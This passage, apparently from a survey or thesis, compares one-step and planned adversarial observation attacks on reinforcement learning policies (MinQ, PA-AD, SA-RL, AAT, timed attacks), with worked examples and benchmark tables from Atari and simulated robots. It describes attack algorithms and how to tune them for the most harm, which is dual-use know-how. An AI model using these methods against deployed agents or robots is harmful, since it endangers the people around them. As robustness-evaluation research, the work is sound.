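By the same reasoning, if V − W* varies by at most δ between states, MinQ's choice at each step is at most γδ worse than the best choice, so its total shortfall is at most γδ/(1−γ). MinQ can therefore be close to optimal even when an attack is very damaging, as long as the attack lowers the value of every state by about the same amount.

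### Sobel's conditions for a myopic optimum

Operations researchers studied a related question decades before anyone attacked neural networks. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, calls an optimum myopic if it follows from a static problem, one with no future in it. His paper gives three principal conditions:

- The reward is the sum of one term that depends on the state and another that depends on the action.
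- The next state depends on the action but not on the current state.
- The decision-maker can repeat the static solution forever.

To see why these conditions help, write the reward as K(s) + L(a). The present action determines L(a) now and the chance of each K(s′) at the next step. It has no effect on anything after that, because the next action determines the following state regardless of where it starts. An attacker who controls the victim's actions can therefore minimise

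L(a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|a) K(s′)

at every step. The third condition matters because an attacker's options can differ from state to state. An action that is easy to induce now may lead to a state where the attacker can't induce it again.

MinQ differs slightly from this criterion because it also includes what the victim would earn from its own later actions, even though a continuing attack will change them. The two criteria agree if the victim plays optimally and every action is available in every state. Such a victim would choose the same action everywhere, so V(s) is K(s) plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the attacker's choice.

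Few control tasks meet the second condition, because where a car or robot goes next depends on where it is now. The lane doesn't meet it either, yet MinQ is optimal there, so the conditions aren't necessary. They also aren't quite sufficient as Sobel first stated them. *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* shows by example that the assumptions must be somewhat stronger and offers several ways to strengthen them. Later papers identify more classes of problems with myopic optima, including the harvesting and advertising models in Sobel (1990), *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models*, and the investment models in *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes*. These special cases are useful, but someone evaluating a robot policy can seldom rely on them.

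### How often one round is enough

The best available evidence on how often one greedy round succeeds comes from ordinary reward-seeking agents. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) listed every state of 155 deterministic tasks drawn from Atari games, Procgen games and the MiniGrid gridworlds. Some tasks had tens of millions of states, and episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. For each task, they calculated the Q values of a policy that acts at random and checked whether acting greedily on those values was optimal. Acting greedily was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, about two-thirds, and in 80 of the 95 tasks that PPO could solve within five million steps.

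A few more steps of planning often help when one isn't enough. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) repeated the calculation with "sticky" actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action at random. Greedy choices on the random policy's Q values came within 5% of the best return in more than half the tasks. Many more tasks reached that level after two to five steps of value iteration, far fewer than the 69 steps needed to guarantee closing half the gap at γ = 0.99. Bertsekas, whose work Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, explains the speed by showing that one-step lookahead is equivalent to a step of Newton's method on the Bellman equation, and Newton's method often converges quickly.

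These results probably make greedy attacks look better than they are, so two-thirds is not a reliable estimate of how often MinQ is optimal. A random policy reaches rewards and dangers more often when they are nearby, so a planner can use its values to choose a direction. A competent victim recovers from most bad positions, so V is nearly the same across them. In the corridor without slips, the greedy attacker could not detect the drop because the victim recovered perfectly. The budget also limits an attacker's options, whereas the agents in these studies could choose any action.

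### A decoy that keeps the attacker busy

MinQ can also fail when there are no ties and its attack appears to work. In the corridor without slips, the attacker could also have a decoy at position 0, a perturbation that costs the victim 0.5 of that step's reward and leaves it where it is. The decoy has a Q value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 and a push has a Q value of 10, so the greedy attacker chooses the decoy at every step. This reduces the victim's return to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, but three pushes would reduce it to 2.71.

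With a longer horizon, an attack that halves the return can be far from the worst case. At γ = 0.99, the decoy reduces the return from 100 to 50, while three pushes reduce it to 2.97. An evaluator who saw only the drop to 50 could easily think the attack was close to the worst case. The trap example of Sun and colleagues, described in the background section, shows the same problem.

At γ = 0.9, an attacker finds the pushes if it plans three steps ahead, or if it plans as if the attack had a 50% chance of continuing after each step. The second attacker expects a return of 8.18 from pushing and 9.09 from repeating the decoy.

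The evaluator can look for a better attack by changing one perturbation, resuming MinQ afterwards, and checking whether the return falls. This is part of a second round of policy iteration. If no such change lowers the return in any state, MinQ is optimal. Otherwise, let c be the largest reduction that one change achieves in any state. A result of Porteus (1971), which Singh and Yee cite, then implies that MinQ falls short of the best attack by at most c/(1−γ).

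The check has to include states that the attack doesn't visit. If the attacker leaves the victim alone when it sees no gain, a victim that starts at position 0 stays there under MinQ, for a return of 5. Pushing it once and then resuming MinQ gives 5.95, and leaving it alone once gives 5.5. Both returns are higher than 5, so no single change at position 0 helps the attacker. A single change helps only at position 1, where a push reduces the return from 5.5 to 1.9. An evaluator who tested only the states in recorded attacks would wrongly conclude that MinQ was optimal.

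### Counterexamples for four types of attack

Sun and colleagues proved that four common greedy criteria can fail to find the best attack: MinBest, MinQ, MaxDiff and MaxWorst, which raises the probability of the worst action. None of them has what the paper calls an "optimal formulation", which requires every attack that satisfies the criterion to be a best attack, for every MDP, victim and budget.

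The construction for MinBest needs only two decisions, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions. At the first decision, the victim either stops and collects a reward of 4, or continues. If it continues, it chooses between rewards of 10 and 0. The victim continues with probability 0.6 and then chooses the 10 with probability 0.6. Rewards are not discounted, and the attacker can shift either probability by up to 0.3.

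| | Chance of continuing | Chance of choosing the 10 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.6 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| MinBest or MinQ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Best attack | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

Continuing is worth 6 to an unattacked victim and stopping is worth 4, so both MinBest and MinQ discourage continuing. But the attacker will also interfere with the second decision, which reduces the value of continuing to 3. The best attack therefore encourages the victim to continue. A greedy attacker makes this mistake even with perfect knowledge of Q, because V and W* rank the two actions in opposite orders.

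Sun and colleagues claim that the MinBest criterion can exclude every optimal attack, but for the other three criteria they claim only that some attacks satisfying them may not be optimal. Their example of MinQ against a victim that acts randomly supports the stronger claim for MinQ too, because MinQ has only one solution there and it isn't optimal.

MaxDiff can do much worse in the two-decision task. If it measures change by total variation distance, raising a probability by 0.3 counts the same as lowering it by 0.3, so the attacks that satisfy the criterion leave expected rewards anywhere from 3.1 to 8.5. If it uses Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, it selects the attack that makes each unlikely action even rarer. The victim then continues with probability 0.9 and chooses the 10 with probability 0.9, and its expected reward rises from 5.2 to 8.5.

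One version of MaxWorst fails even when there is only one decision. Suppose three actions give rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the victim chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An attacker who can move 0.2 of the probability to the worst action satisfies the criterion by taking it from either of the others. Taking it from the best action leaves an expected reward of 4.5, while taking it from the middle one leaves 5.5. The failure occurs because the criterion does not specify which action should lose probability, and it has nothing to do with planning.

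### A test with two states

Existence proofs don't show how large the shortfall usually is. Sun and colleagues also tried MinBest, MaxWorst and MaxDiff on an MDP with two states, three actions and γ = 0.8. The attacker could change the victim's action probabilities only in the first state, and by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.2. All three attacks missed the optimum, but the researchers' planned attack, PA-AD, found it.

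The paper's test does not include MinQ, but the published rewards, transition probabilities and victim policy are enough to calculate MinQ's effect. The table gives the discounted value of the first state, calculated by reading the published lists state by state.

| Attack | Value of the first state |
|---|---|
| None | 1.561 |
| MinBest, lowering the most likely action | 1.594 |
| MinBest, lowering the action with the highest Q | 1.398 |
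| MaxWorst, raising the action with the lowest Q | 1.411 |
| MinQ | 1.380 |
| Best attack | 1.379 |

MinQ achieves more than 99% of the possible reduction. Its shortfall is about 0.001, well below the 0.146 allowed by the γ bound. MinBest's effect depends heavily on whether "best" means most likely or most valuable, because this victim's most likely action isn't its most valuable one, and discouraging the most likely action helps the victim. In this small example, choosing the wrong criterion weakens these attacks far more than failing to plan does. But the example isn't a demanding test of planning, because the attacker can interfere in only one of the two states and can't set up a more damaging perturbation elsewhere.

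## Comparing one-step and planned attacks by experiment

Researchers can calculate the best attack on a car in a lane or a victim in a corridor, but not on a policy that plays a video game. For such a policy, they train a planned attack and compare its effect with that of a one-step attack. The result depends on how well the training worked as well as on the value of planning, so the planned attack sometimes does less harm than the one-step attack.

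### SA-RL: learning the perturbation directly

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, introduced the attack that later papers call SA-RL. It applies reinforcement learning to the attacker's MDP. The attacker is a neural network that takes in the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ. Training repeats these steps:

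1. The attacker draws a perturbation Δ from its network.
2. If s + Δ lies outside the permitted set B(s), the program moves it to the nearest permitted point. When the budget limits each coordinate to ε, this means clipping each coordinate.
3. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state s′.
4. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s′. After each batch of steps, an algorithm such as PPO makes the perturbations that led to low rewards more likely.

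The attack is planned because the algorithm credits each perturbation with the losses the victim suffers later, as the attack continues. The algorithm never uses the victim's gradients, so the attacker only has to run the victim and record what happens. Zhang and colleagues call the trained attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best attack.

### PA-AD: learning which way to push the victim

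SA-RL has to output one number for each number in the observation, which is 28,224 per step for an Atari victim. An untrained attacker sets them more or less at random, and random perturbations are weak. If all the components of the victim's gradient have the same size, moving each of n inputs by ε in a random direction typically changes the output only 1/√n as much as moving each in the right direction. The change is then smaller by a factor of 168 for the Atari victim and about 3 for a robot with 11 sensor readings.

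The corridor without slips shows how this affects learning. Suppose that only 1% of the permitted observations make the victim move outward. An attacker that starts the victim at position 0 and picks observations at random needs about a million steps, on average, to push it over the drop for the first time. Until then, every step earns the same reward, so the attacker has no evidence that one perturbation is better than another. If the attacker instead picks at random between "outward" and "inward", and can reliably find an observation that produces the chosen move, the first fall takes 12 steps on average.

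Sun and colleagues built PA-AD around this second approach. It divides the work between a "director", which learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's behaviour, and an "actor", which uses the victim's gradient to find a suitable observation. At each step:

1. The director looks at the true state and names a target. If the victim always takes its top-rated action, the target is one of the available actions. If the victim draws its actions at random, the target is a direction in which to change the action probabilities. For a robot, it is a set of motor commands.
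2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation that moves the victim as far as possible towards the target.
3. The victim acts, and the director learns from the state, the target, the negative of the reward and the next state.

In an attack on an Atari DQN, the director therefore chooses among at most 18 options per step, while the SA-RL adversary chooses among all permitted images.

The attacker loses nothing by pushing as far as possible in the chosen direction, because the victim's expected return at a state is a weighted average over its actions. If shifting some probability from one action to another lowers that return, shifting more lowers it further. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director produces an optimal attack if the actor solves its search exactly. In their main experiments the actor takes a single gradient step, and for victims with stochastic policies it solves a relaxed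 version of the search, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

In CartPole, a small task where the victim balances a pole, SA-RL and PA-AD ended up equally strong, although PA-AD learned faster. In MountainCar, another small task, where the lowest possible score is −200, PA-AD reduced the victim's score to −199.45 and SA-RL only to −128 after the same number of training steps. MountainCar's state has only two numbers, so the size of the observation can't explain SA-RL's weaker result. Sun and colleagues attribute it to sparse rewards, which give the attacker little to learn from until it has done serious harm.

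### What makes a comparison fair

Both attacks need the same budget and the same measure of distance, because a limit on each pixel and a limit on the total change to the image allow very different perturbations. The comparison also needs several values of ε, because both attacks may reduce the victim to the lowest possible score when ε is very large and have no effect when it is very small, which would make them look equally strong.

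The attacks should perturb the same number of steps and have the same option to leave a step unperturbed. A greedy attack that must use its full budget at every step will sometimes help the victim, so a planned attack without that restriction will look better for reasons unrelated to planning.

The comparison also depends on how each attack searches for perturbations. If the one-step attack takes one gradient step and the planned attack takes ten, a difference in results could come from either the criterion or the quality of the search. Both attacks should also assume the same knowledge of the victim. PA-AD needs the victim's network and SA-RL doesn't, so an evaluator who owns the policy can use either, while an outsider may have only SA-RL or an attack computed on a substitute policy.

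A learned attack needs enough training and tuning to be effective. Sun and colleagues trained both planned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, on a simulated walking robot with 216 combinations of training settings. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the reward below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, compared with 4,472 without an attack. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers reduced it below 2,000. An evaluator would need to try 14 random combinations for about a 95% chance of finding a PA-AD attacker that strong, and 206 for the same chance with SA-RL. One training run that produces a weak attack is therefore very weak evidence that the victim is robust.

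Tuning also biases the comparison, because the best score among many attackers is partly due to luck. The evaluator should choose the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and report its score on another. Finally, the comparison should cover several separately trained victims, because a learned attacker may exploit weaknesses specific to one network.

### Atari victims without robust training

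Sun and colleagues ran the widest comparison on ordinary victims, attacking seven DQN policies and six policies trained with A2C. In these experiments, the A2C policies sampled their actions from the probabilities they computed. SA-RL and PA-AD were trained for 5 million frames against each DQN policy and 10 million against each A2C policy. Within each game, all attacks used the same ε, and each score is an average over 1,000 episodes.

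The one-step attacks were MinBest, MaxDiff, a stronger version of MinBest that takes ten gradient steps with momentum and, for DQN only, MinQ. The table shows whichever of these reduced the score most, and the last column gives that reduction as a share of the reduction PA-AD caused.

| Victim | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | One-step share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN Boxing | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 | 57% |
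| DQN Pong | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 | 83% |
| DQN RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 | 88% |
| DQN Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 | 88% |
| DQN Seaquest | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 | over 99% |
| DQN Alien | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 | 62% |
| DQN Tutankham | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 | 89% |
| A2C Breakout | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 | 90% |
| A2C Seaquest | 1,752 | 46 | 1,752 | 4 | 98% |
| A2C Pong | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 | 94% |
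| A2C Alien | 1,615 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 | 61% |
| A2C Tutankham | 258 | 134 | 260 | 71 | 66% |
| A2C RoadRunner | 34,367 | 5,410 | 36,550 | 2,773 | 92% |

The best one-step attack did a median of 88% of the harm that PA-AD did. Against the DQN victims in Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham, PA-AD reduced the score to the lowest the game allows, so no attack could do more harm. In the other games a stronger attack may exist, and measured against it, the one-step attack's share would be lower.

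The difference between the two attacks can be important even when the share is high. In RoadRunner, the DQN victim kept an eighth of its score under MinQ and none of it under PA-AD. The scores under MinQ had a standard deviation of 12,331, about twice their mean. An attack that reduced the score to zero in 82% of episodes and left it at about 32,000 in the rest would produce these figures, so MinQ may have failed completely in some episodes.

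Seaquest shows how much the search can matter. Ordinary MinBest, which takes one gradient step, left the DQN victim with 3,820 points. The ten-step version left it with 2,337 and closed 98% of the gap to PA-AD without any planning. The remaining 33-point difference is smaller than its standard error. An evaluator who compared only ordinary MinBest with PA-AD would probably have attributed the whole gap to planning.

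The table also favors the one-step attacks by using hindsight, since an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which criterion will work. MaxDiff, for example, only lowered the DQN Boxing victim's score from 96 to 95. MinQ did less harm than ordinary MinBest to six of the seven DQN victims, although it took ten gradient steps and MinBest took one. One possible reason is that MinQ has to make the victim choose one particular action, which may be impossible when ε is small, while MinBest only has to make it choose any action other than its preferred one. Errors in the DQN's Q values could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't show which reason matters more.

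SA-RL had little or no effect on most victims and did less harm than MinBest to all thirteen. It left the DQN Seaquest victim with 8,152 points, almost the same as the 8,177 under random noise. Sun and colleagues report that SA-RL didn't converge within the allotted training. It has the right objective, since its best solution is a best attack, but an attacker that hasn't learned to meet that objective can do less harm than a single gradient step on a crude objective.

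All these results are for very small perturbations. In twelve of the thirteen cases, ε was no more than about half a brightness level on the 256-level scale. In the other, the A2C Seaquest victim, it was slightly more than one level. The comparison might come out differently for an attacker who has to show the victim an ordinary 8-bit image.

### Simulated robots

SA-RL works much better on robots with a short list of sensor readings. The next table covers PPO policies for four simulated robots, with each figure averaged over 50 episodes. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs.

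| Robot | Readings | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The PA-AD column comes from Sun and colleagues. All sixteen of their averages for random noise, MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa and SA-RL match those that Zhang and colleagues had published. The two papers also used the same victims, with a single trained policy for each robot, so they don't provide two independent measurements of how far Robust Sarsa falls short of SA-RL.

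The attacks have equal budgets but were not tuned equally. Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 trained PA-AD attackers and the strongest of 30 Robust Sarsa critics, while MaxDiff has no critic to select. But luck in choosing among 50 attackers can't explain the main differences. On Walker, if all 50 were equally strong, luck would lower the reported PA-AD score by only about 40 points, and the gap to SA-RL is 282.

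The planned attacks changed the robots' behavior as well as their reward. Zhang and colleagues observed that Robust Sarsa made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving, which left them a small positive reward, while SA-RL made them move in the opposite direction, which earned a large negative one. An evaluator who saw only the robot standing still could easily conclude that an attack could do nothing worse, and would miss an important danger if a robot walking backwards could hit someone.

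PA-AD isn't always the stronger of the two planned attacks. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL lowered the score by 304 points more than PA-AD did, a difference of more than five standard errors, so the PA-AD attacker for that robot was not the best possible attack. An evaluator with enough resources should train both.

The choice of one-step criterion often made a bigger difference than planning. Zhang and colleagues also tested the critic-based attack that goes back to Pattanaik and colleagues, which left Ant with 4,934 points, compared with 268 under Robust Sarsa. The difference between these two one-step attacks is 4,666 points, larger than the 2,848 between Robust Sarsa and the planned attack PA-AD. The gap between the weakest and strongest one-step attacks was larger than the gap between the strongest one-step attack and the strongest planned one on all four robots and on eleven of the thirteen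 Atari victims.

The planned attacks didn't take especially long to train here. On one graphics card, PA-AD took less than an hour and a half on Walker and 3.8 hours on Ant, while SA-RL took 1.9 and 4.9 hours. Training many attackers to find a good one multiplies these times, but Robust Sarsa also requires training and selecting critics.

### Smaller tasks and transfer between victims

On a small enough task, a researcher can compute the best attack exactly instead of relying on training to find it. Russo and Proutiere did this for a grid of 36 cells in which the victim tries to reach either of two corners. The attacker could misreport the victim's position by one cell. The best attack kept the victim from ever reaching either corner for 27 of the 34 starting cells. MinQ, a one-step attack that uses action values, did the same for 26, while MinBest, a one-step attack that uses only the victim's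 preferences, did so for only 10.

They then trained planned attacks with DDPG for tasks too large to solve exactly, and compared them with a gradient version of MinQ at ε = 0.05. They trained the planned attack against one victim and also tested it on other victims for the same task. The table gives the average change in discounted return.

| Task | One-step, all victims | Planned, training victim | Planned, all victims |
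|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −14.5% | −49.9% | −28.5% |
| CartPole | −5.3% | −16.5% | −16.8% |
| Continuous MountainCar | −1.5% | −10.4% | −11.0% |
| LunarLander | +1.3% | −17.9% | −11.8% |

The first two rows describe DQN victims, and the last two describe DDPG victims with continuous actions. The planned attack outperformed the one-step attack in every row, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair because the one-step attack had to use the full ε at every step.

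Russo and Proutiere say that their attacks generalise well to other victims, which is true of CartPole and continuous MountainCar but less so of ordinary MountainCar. If the three DQN victims count equally, the average of 28.5% implies that the two the attack was not trained on lost only about 18%, compared with roughly 14.5% under the one-step attack. Most of the planned attack's advantage came from the victim it was trained on, so an evaluator should train a new attack for each policy rather than reuse an old one.

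A planned attack can also use the one-step gradient to learn faster. An attacker that learns by trial and error has to try random perturbations, and Russo and Proutiere sometimes combined these with a gradient step towards the victim's least likely action. They gave the gradient more weight in states where the victim had a strong preference among actions. In MountainCar, the victim's average score was −103 without an attack, −135 under the one-step attack, −163 under a planned attack with random exploration and −174 under a planned attack with gradient-assisted exploration. The benefit of using the gradient depended strongly on the settings.

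Their Pong experiment supports the idea that SA-RL fails because the observations are large. They described the screen by four numbers, the positions of the two bats and the two coordinates of the ball, and let the attacker shift one of these by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attack reduced a DQN victim's score from the maximum almost to the minimum. In the study by Sun and colleagues, SA-RL left Pong victims with 20 points. The two attacks had different budgets, though, because moving an object changes a few pixels by a large amount, which would exceed the limit on each pixel in Sun and colleagues' study. The attacker also has to know in advance which features matter, and these may be hard to define for a camera on a busy street.

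### An attack with memory

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, plan attacks differently. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on recordings of earlier attacks. Their attack, AAT, estimates how much each recorded perturbation hurt the victim in the long run, including what happened as the attack continued, and learns to produce perturbations like the most harmful ones. During an attack, it uses the recent states, actions and perturbations as well as the current state.

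The table shows average scores in Breakout over ten runs for an attacker with access to the victim's network. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method described earlier. TSGE is a planned attack that uses a separate deception policy to guide its perturbations.

| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 385 | 416 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 35 | 35 | 41 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 54 | 48 | 66 |
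| TSGE | 6 | 15 | 25 | 34 |
| AAT | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

AAT did much more harm than FGSM, while PA-AD did less harm than FGSM to all four victims. The PA-AD result reverses what Sun and colleagues found in the same game, where their A2C victim scored 86 points under ordinary MinBest and 44 under PA-AD. A fully trained PA-AD attacker that could produce the same observations should do at least as much harm as a one-step attack, so its training, search or budget probably put it at a disadvantage here.

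It's hard to tell whether the attacks had equal perturbation budgets. He et al. limit the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation, whereas PA-AD and FGSM usually limit the change to each pixel. AAT's training penalises large perturbations, but its published procedure doesn't clip them to the limit during an attack. The researchers also report that AAT altered images less visibly than its rivals did, so the perturbation sizes apparently differed, but not in a way that favoured AAT. The table is therefore stronger evidence that one-step attacks can be improved on than it is for any ranking of the planned attacks.

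He et al. attribute PA-AD's weakness to its looking only at the current state and ignoring earlier perturbations. But an attacker doesn't need memory to attack optimally if the victim has none and the attacker sees the full state, as the background section explained. PA-AD's director also takes later rewards into account. Memory can help when the current observation leaves something out, such as the speed of a ball, or when having memory makes the network easier to train. He et al. tested AAT with one to five time windows and found that three worked well, but even the shortest setting covered five steps, so the test doesn't show how AAT performs without any history.

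The planned attack, AAT, worked better when trained on recordings of the greedy attack, FGSM, than on recordings of random perturbations. The best training data came from episodes in which FGSM had cut the victim's score by more than 80%. With these recordings, AAT reduced a DQN victim's score in Seaquest from 2,385 points to 360. With episodes in which FGSM had cut the score by 50% to 80%, AAT reduced it to 367. With random recordings, AAT only reduced it to 2,326, so it had learned almost nothing. Random recordings were more useful in Qbert, where AAT reduced the score from 17,891 to 5,021, but with the best FGSM recordings it reduced the score to 237.

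FGSM became much weaker when the attacker had no access to the victim and used a substitute policy instead. The victim still scored between 118 and 130 points in Breakout under FGSM, compared with 98 to 124 under PA-AD and 20 to 28 under AAT. Which of FGSM and PA-AD is stronger therefore depends partly on what the attacker knows.

He and colleagues also describe a simulated football match in which the attacks caused different mistakes. FGSM often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make it pass to an opponent, who then had a chance to score. Like the robots that walked backwards, the player attacked with AAT did something worse than fail at its task.

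There is less evidence about robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Wu and colleagues compared their fixed patch, described earlier, only with random disturbances, so the experiment doesn't show how much more an attacker could achieve by planning each perturbation during the run.

### Why the gap varies so much

Some of the results are close because the score has a minimum. In games such as RoadRunner and Tutankham the minimum is zero, so once a one-step attack has removed most of the score, a planned attack can't lower it much further. Rewards in Ant and HalfCheetah can be negative, so an attack can push the score below zero by making the agent walk backwards. The minimum can't explain the near tie in DQN Seaquest, where both attacks left the victim with more than 2,000 points. PA-AD, using a larger budget, left the A2C victim with only four.

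The structure of the task probably matters as well. MinQ is close to optimal when a continuing attack lowers the value of all states by about the same amount. Freeway may nearly meet this condition, because the player scores by repeatedly crossing a road, and an attack that keeps interrupting the crossing does similar harm each time. Boxing may be different, since the attacker might first lead the player into a corner and then exploit its position. Nobody has tested these explanations, which would require estimating both V and W* at many states of each game.

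The size of the observation is the best-supported reason for SA-RL's failure on Atari, since attacks that learn over a few actions or features succeed there. But observation size doesn't explain all the differences between SA-RL and PA-AD. Hopper's observation has only 11 readings, yet the victim scored 160 points under PA-AD and 636 under SA-RL. PA-AD may also benefit from a better starting point. On Ant, it was a strong attack even before training, because its actor always makes a large change to the victim's action, while SA-RL started out like random noise.

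PA-AD could clearly outperform MinQ for reasons other than planning. Its director learns from rewards the victim earned, so it can avoid errors in the victim's Q network. It also learns which actions the actor can induce within the budget. A one-step attack with the same information might close much of the gap.

An experiment could separate these effects by training the same director in two ways. One version would learn from ordinary attacked episodes. The other would perturb one step, let the victim finish the episode undisturbed, and learn from the return that followed. This second version would be a value-aware one-step attack that has the same actor and budget and doesn't need the victim's Q values. If both had enough training, any remaining difference would come from planning. The one-step version would need many more simulated steps because each episode tests only one perturbation.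 A fast simulator would still make it feasible for most of the tasks in this section.

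## When the attack is rare or aims at a chosen outcome

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker could perturb every step and only wanted a low score. Greedy attacks did well partly because perturbing an early step didn't leave fewer perturbations for later, and because most mistakes lower a score. An attacker limited to a few perturbations loses the first advantage, and one who wants the victim to end up in a particular state loses the second.

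A victim that withstands a planned attack may still fail against a rare or targeted one. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, tested their defence against attacks they call myopic, such as MaxDiff, and against more strategic ones, such as PA-AD. But PA-AD, in the form described earlier, perturbs every step and aims for low reward rather than a chosen outcome.

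### Why a shared budget makes steps compete

Suppose the attacker in the slippery corridor is allowed only one push per episode. Without an attack, the victim survives 1,020 steps on average. A push shortens survival by 8 steps at position 0 and by 808 at position 2, beside the drop. MinQ pushes at every position, so it uses its only push on the first step, at position 0. It would do about a hundred times as much harm if it waited until the victim slipped to position 2 by itself, which takes 110 steps on average.

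The table shows the average survival from position 0 under three ways of timing the pushes.

| Pushes allowed | Push immediately | Push only at position 2 | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,012 | 212 | 212 |
| 2 | 932 | 131 | 124 |
| 3 | 269 | 123 | 42 |

An attacker with one push need only wait for the step with the largest one-step loss. With two or three pushes, the best attacker also pushes at position 1, where a push does little harm alone but prepares for the next one. The best choice at position 1 therefore depends on how many pushes are left.

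The attacker's MDP can represent this if its state includes the remaining budget. Write Wₙ(s) for the victim's value under the best attack with n perturbations left, so that W₀ is the unattacked value V. At each step the attacker takes the smaller of two quantities:

- Leave the victim alone: Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Wₙ(s′) ]
- Perturb: min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|s̃) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Wₙ₋₁(s′) ]

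When n is 1, the second quantity contains V and is MinQ's criterion. An attacker with a single perturbation can therefore use MinQ to choose it, and needs foresight only to decide when to apply it. An attacker with more perturbations needs foresight for both decisions.

However, in a 50-step episode, an attacker who waited for position 2 would usually run out of time before using the push. Discounting also favours acting early. With γ = 0.9, the best-timed push lowers the victim's value by 0.49, compared with 0.06 for an immediate one, so good timing multiplies the harm by about nine instead of a hundred.

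### Timing an attack by the victim's preferences

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the strategically timed attack. They start from the full problem of choosing which steps to perturb, and how, with a limit on the number of steps. An episode of L steps has 2ᴸ possible sets of steps to attack, so they replaced the search with a simple rule. The attacker calculates

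c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

and perturbs the observation whenever this gap reaches a threshold β. The perturbation pushes the victim towards its least preferred action. The reasoning is that a well-trained victim has a strong preference only when the choice matters. In Pong, for example, a perturbation just before the ball arrived made the victim move the wrong way and miss, while one applied when the ball was far away had no effect on the score.

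Lin and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C victims in five Atari games. On average, the timed attack did as much harm as an attack on every step while perturbing only 25% of the steps. They tried several thresholds and reported the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack, so an attacker would need trial runs to find that threshold. The threshold doesn't cap the number of perturbations, which depends on how often the gap exceeds it.

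The rule is greedy about timing as well as about the perturbation, since it doesn't account for better moments to attack later. It also uses the probability gap in place of the one-step loss, which can fail badly. The victim in the corridor always moves inward, so its gap is 1 at every position and the rule doesn't distinguish position 0 from position 2.

For a DQN, Lin and colleagues convert Q values into probabilities proportional to e^(Q/T), with T set to 1. With the corridor's discounted Q values, the gap is 0.03, 0.33 and 1.00 at the three positions, so an attacker using a threshold of 0.5 would attack only at position 2. If the values count undiscounted steps of survival, the gap is above 0.999 at all three positions. The rule's usefulness therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and T should be adjusted to that scale.

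In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) choose when to attack by the entropy of the action distribution, which measures how evenly the victim spreads its probability across actions. They report that perturbing about 1% of the frames was enough to defeat a DQN policy in Breakout. They argue that changing the victim's action at any point must lower the total reward, but this is guaranteed only if the victim plays optimally and no other action is equally good. Like the preference gap, entropy describes the victim's policy at one step and does not estimate what happens next. *Deep-attack over the deep reinforcement learning* similarly criticizes threshold rules in general, saying that they have trouble finding the right moment to attack when they ignore long-term effects.

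### Predicting which moments are critical

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the preference gap with a prediction of the consequences. Their critical-point attack first trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker then does the following:

1. It predicts where the victim will be M steps later if nobody interferes.
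2. It lists the possible sequences of altered actions for the next N steps and predicts where each would leave the victim after M steps.
3. It compares the predictions on a measure of danger, such as a car's distance from the centre of the road.
4. It attacks if some sequence changes the measure by more than a threshold, and otherwise waits for the next step.

In a second method, the antagonist attack, a neural network learns by reinforcement learning when to perturb and which action to induce, so the attack needs no measure of danger. The network's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and it can make only a fixed number of perturbations. The table gives the number of perturbed steps each attack needed for a similar effect in two Atari games and TORCS, a car-racing simulator.

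| Task | Timed by preference gap | Critical-point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |

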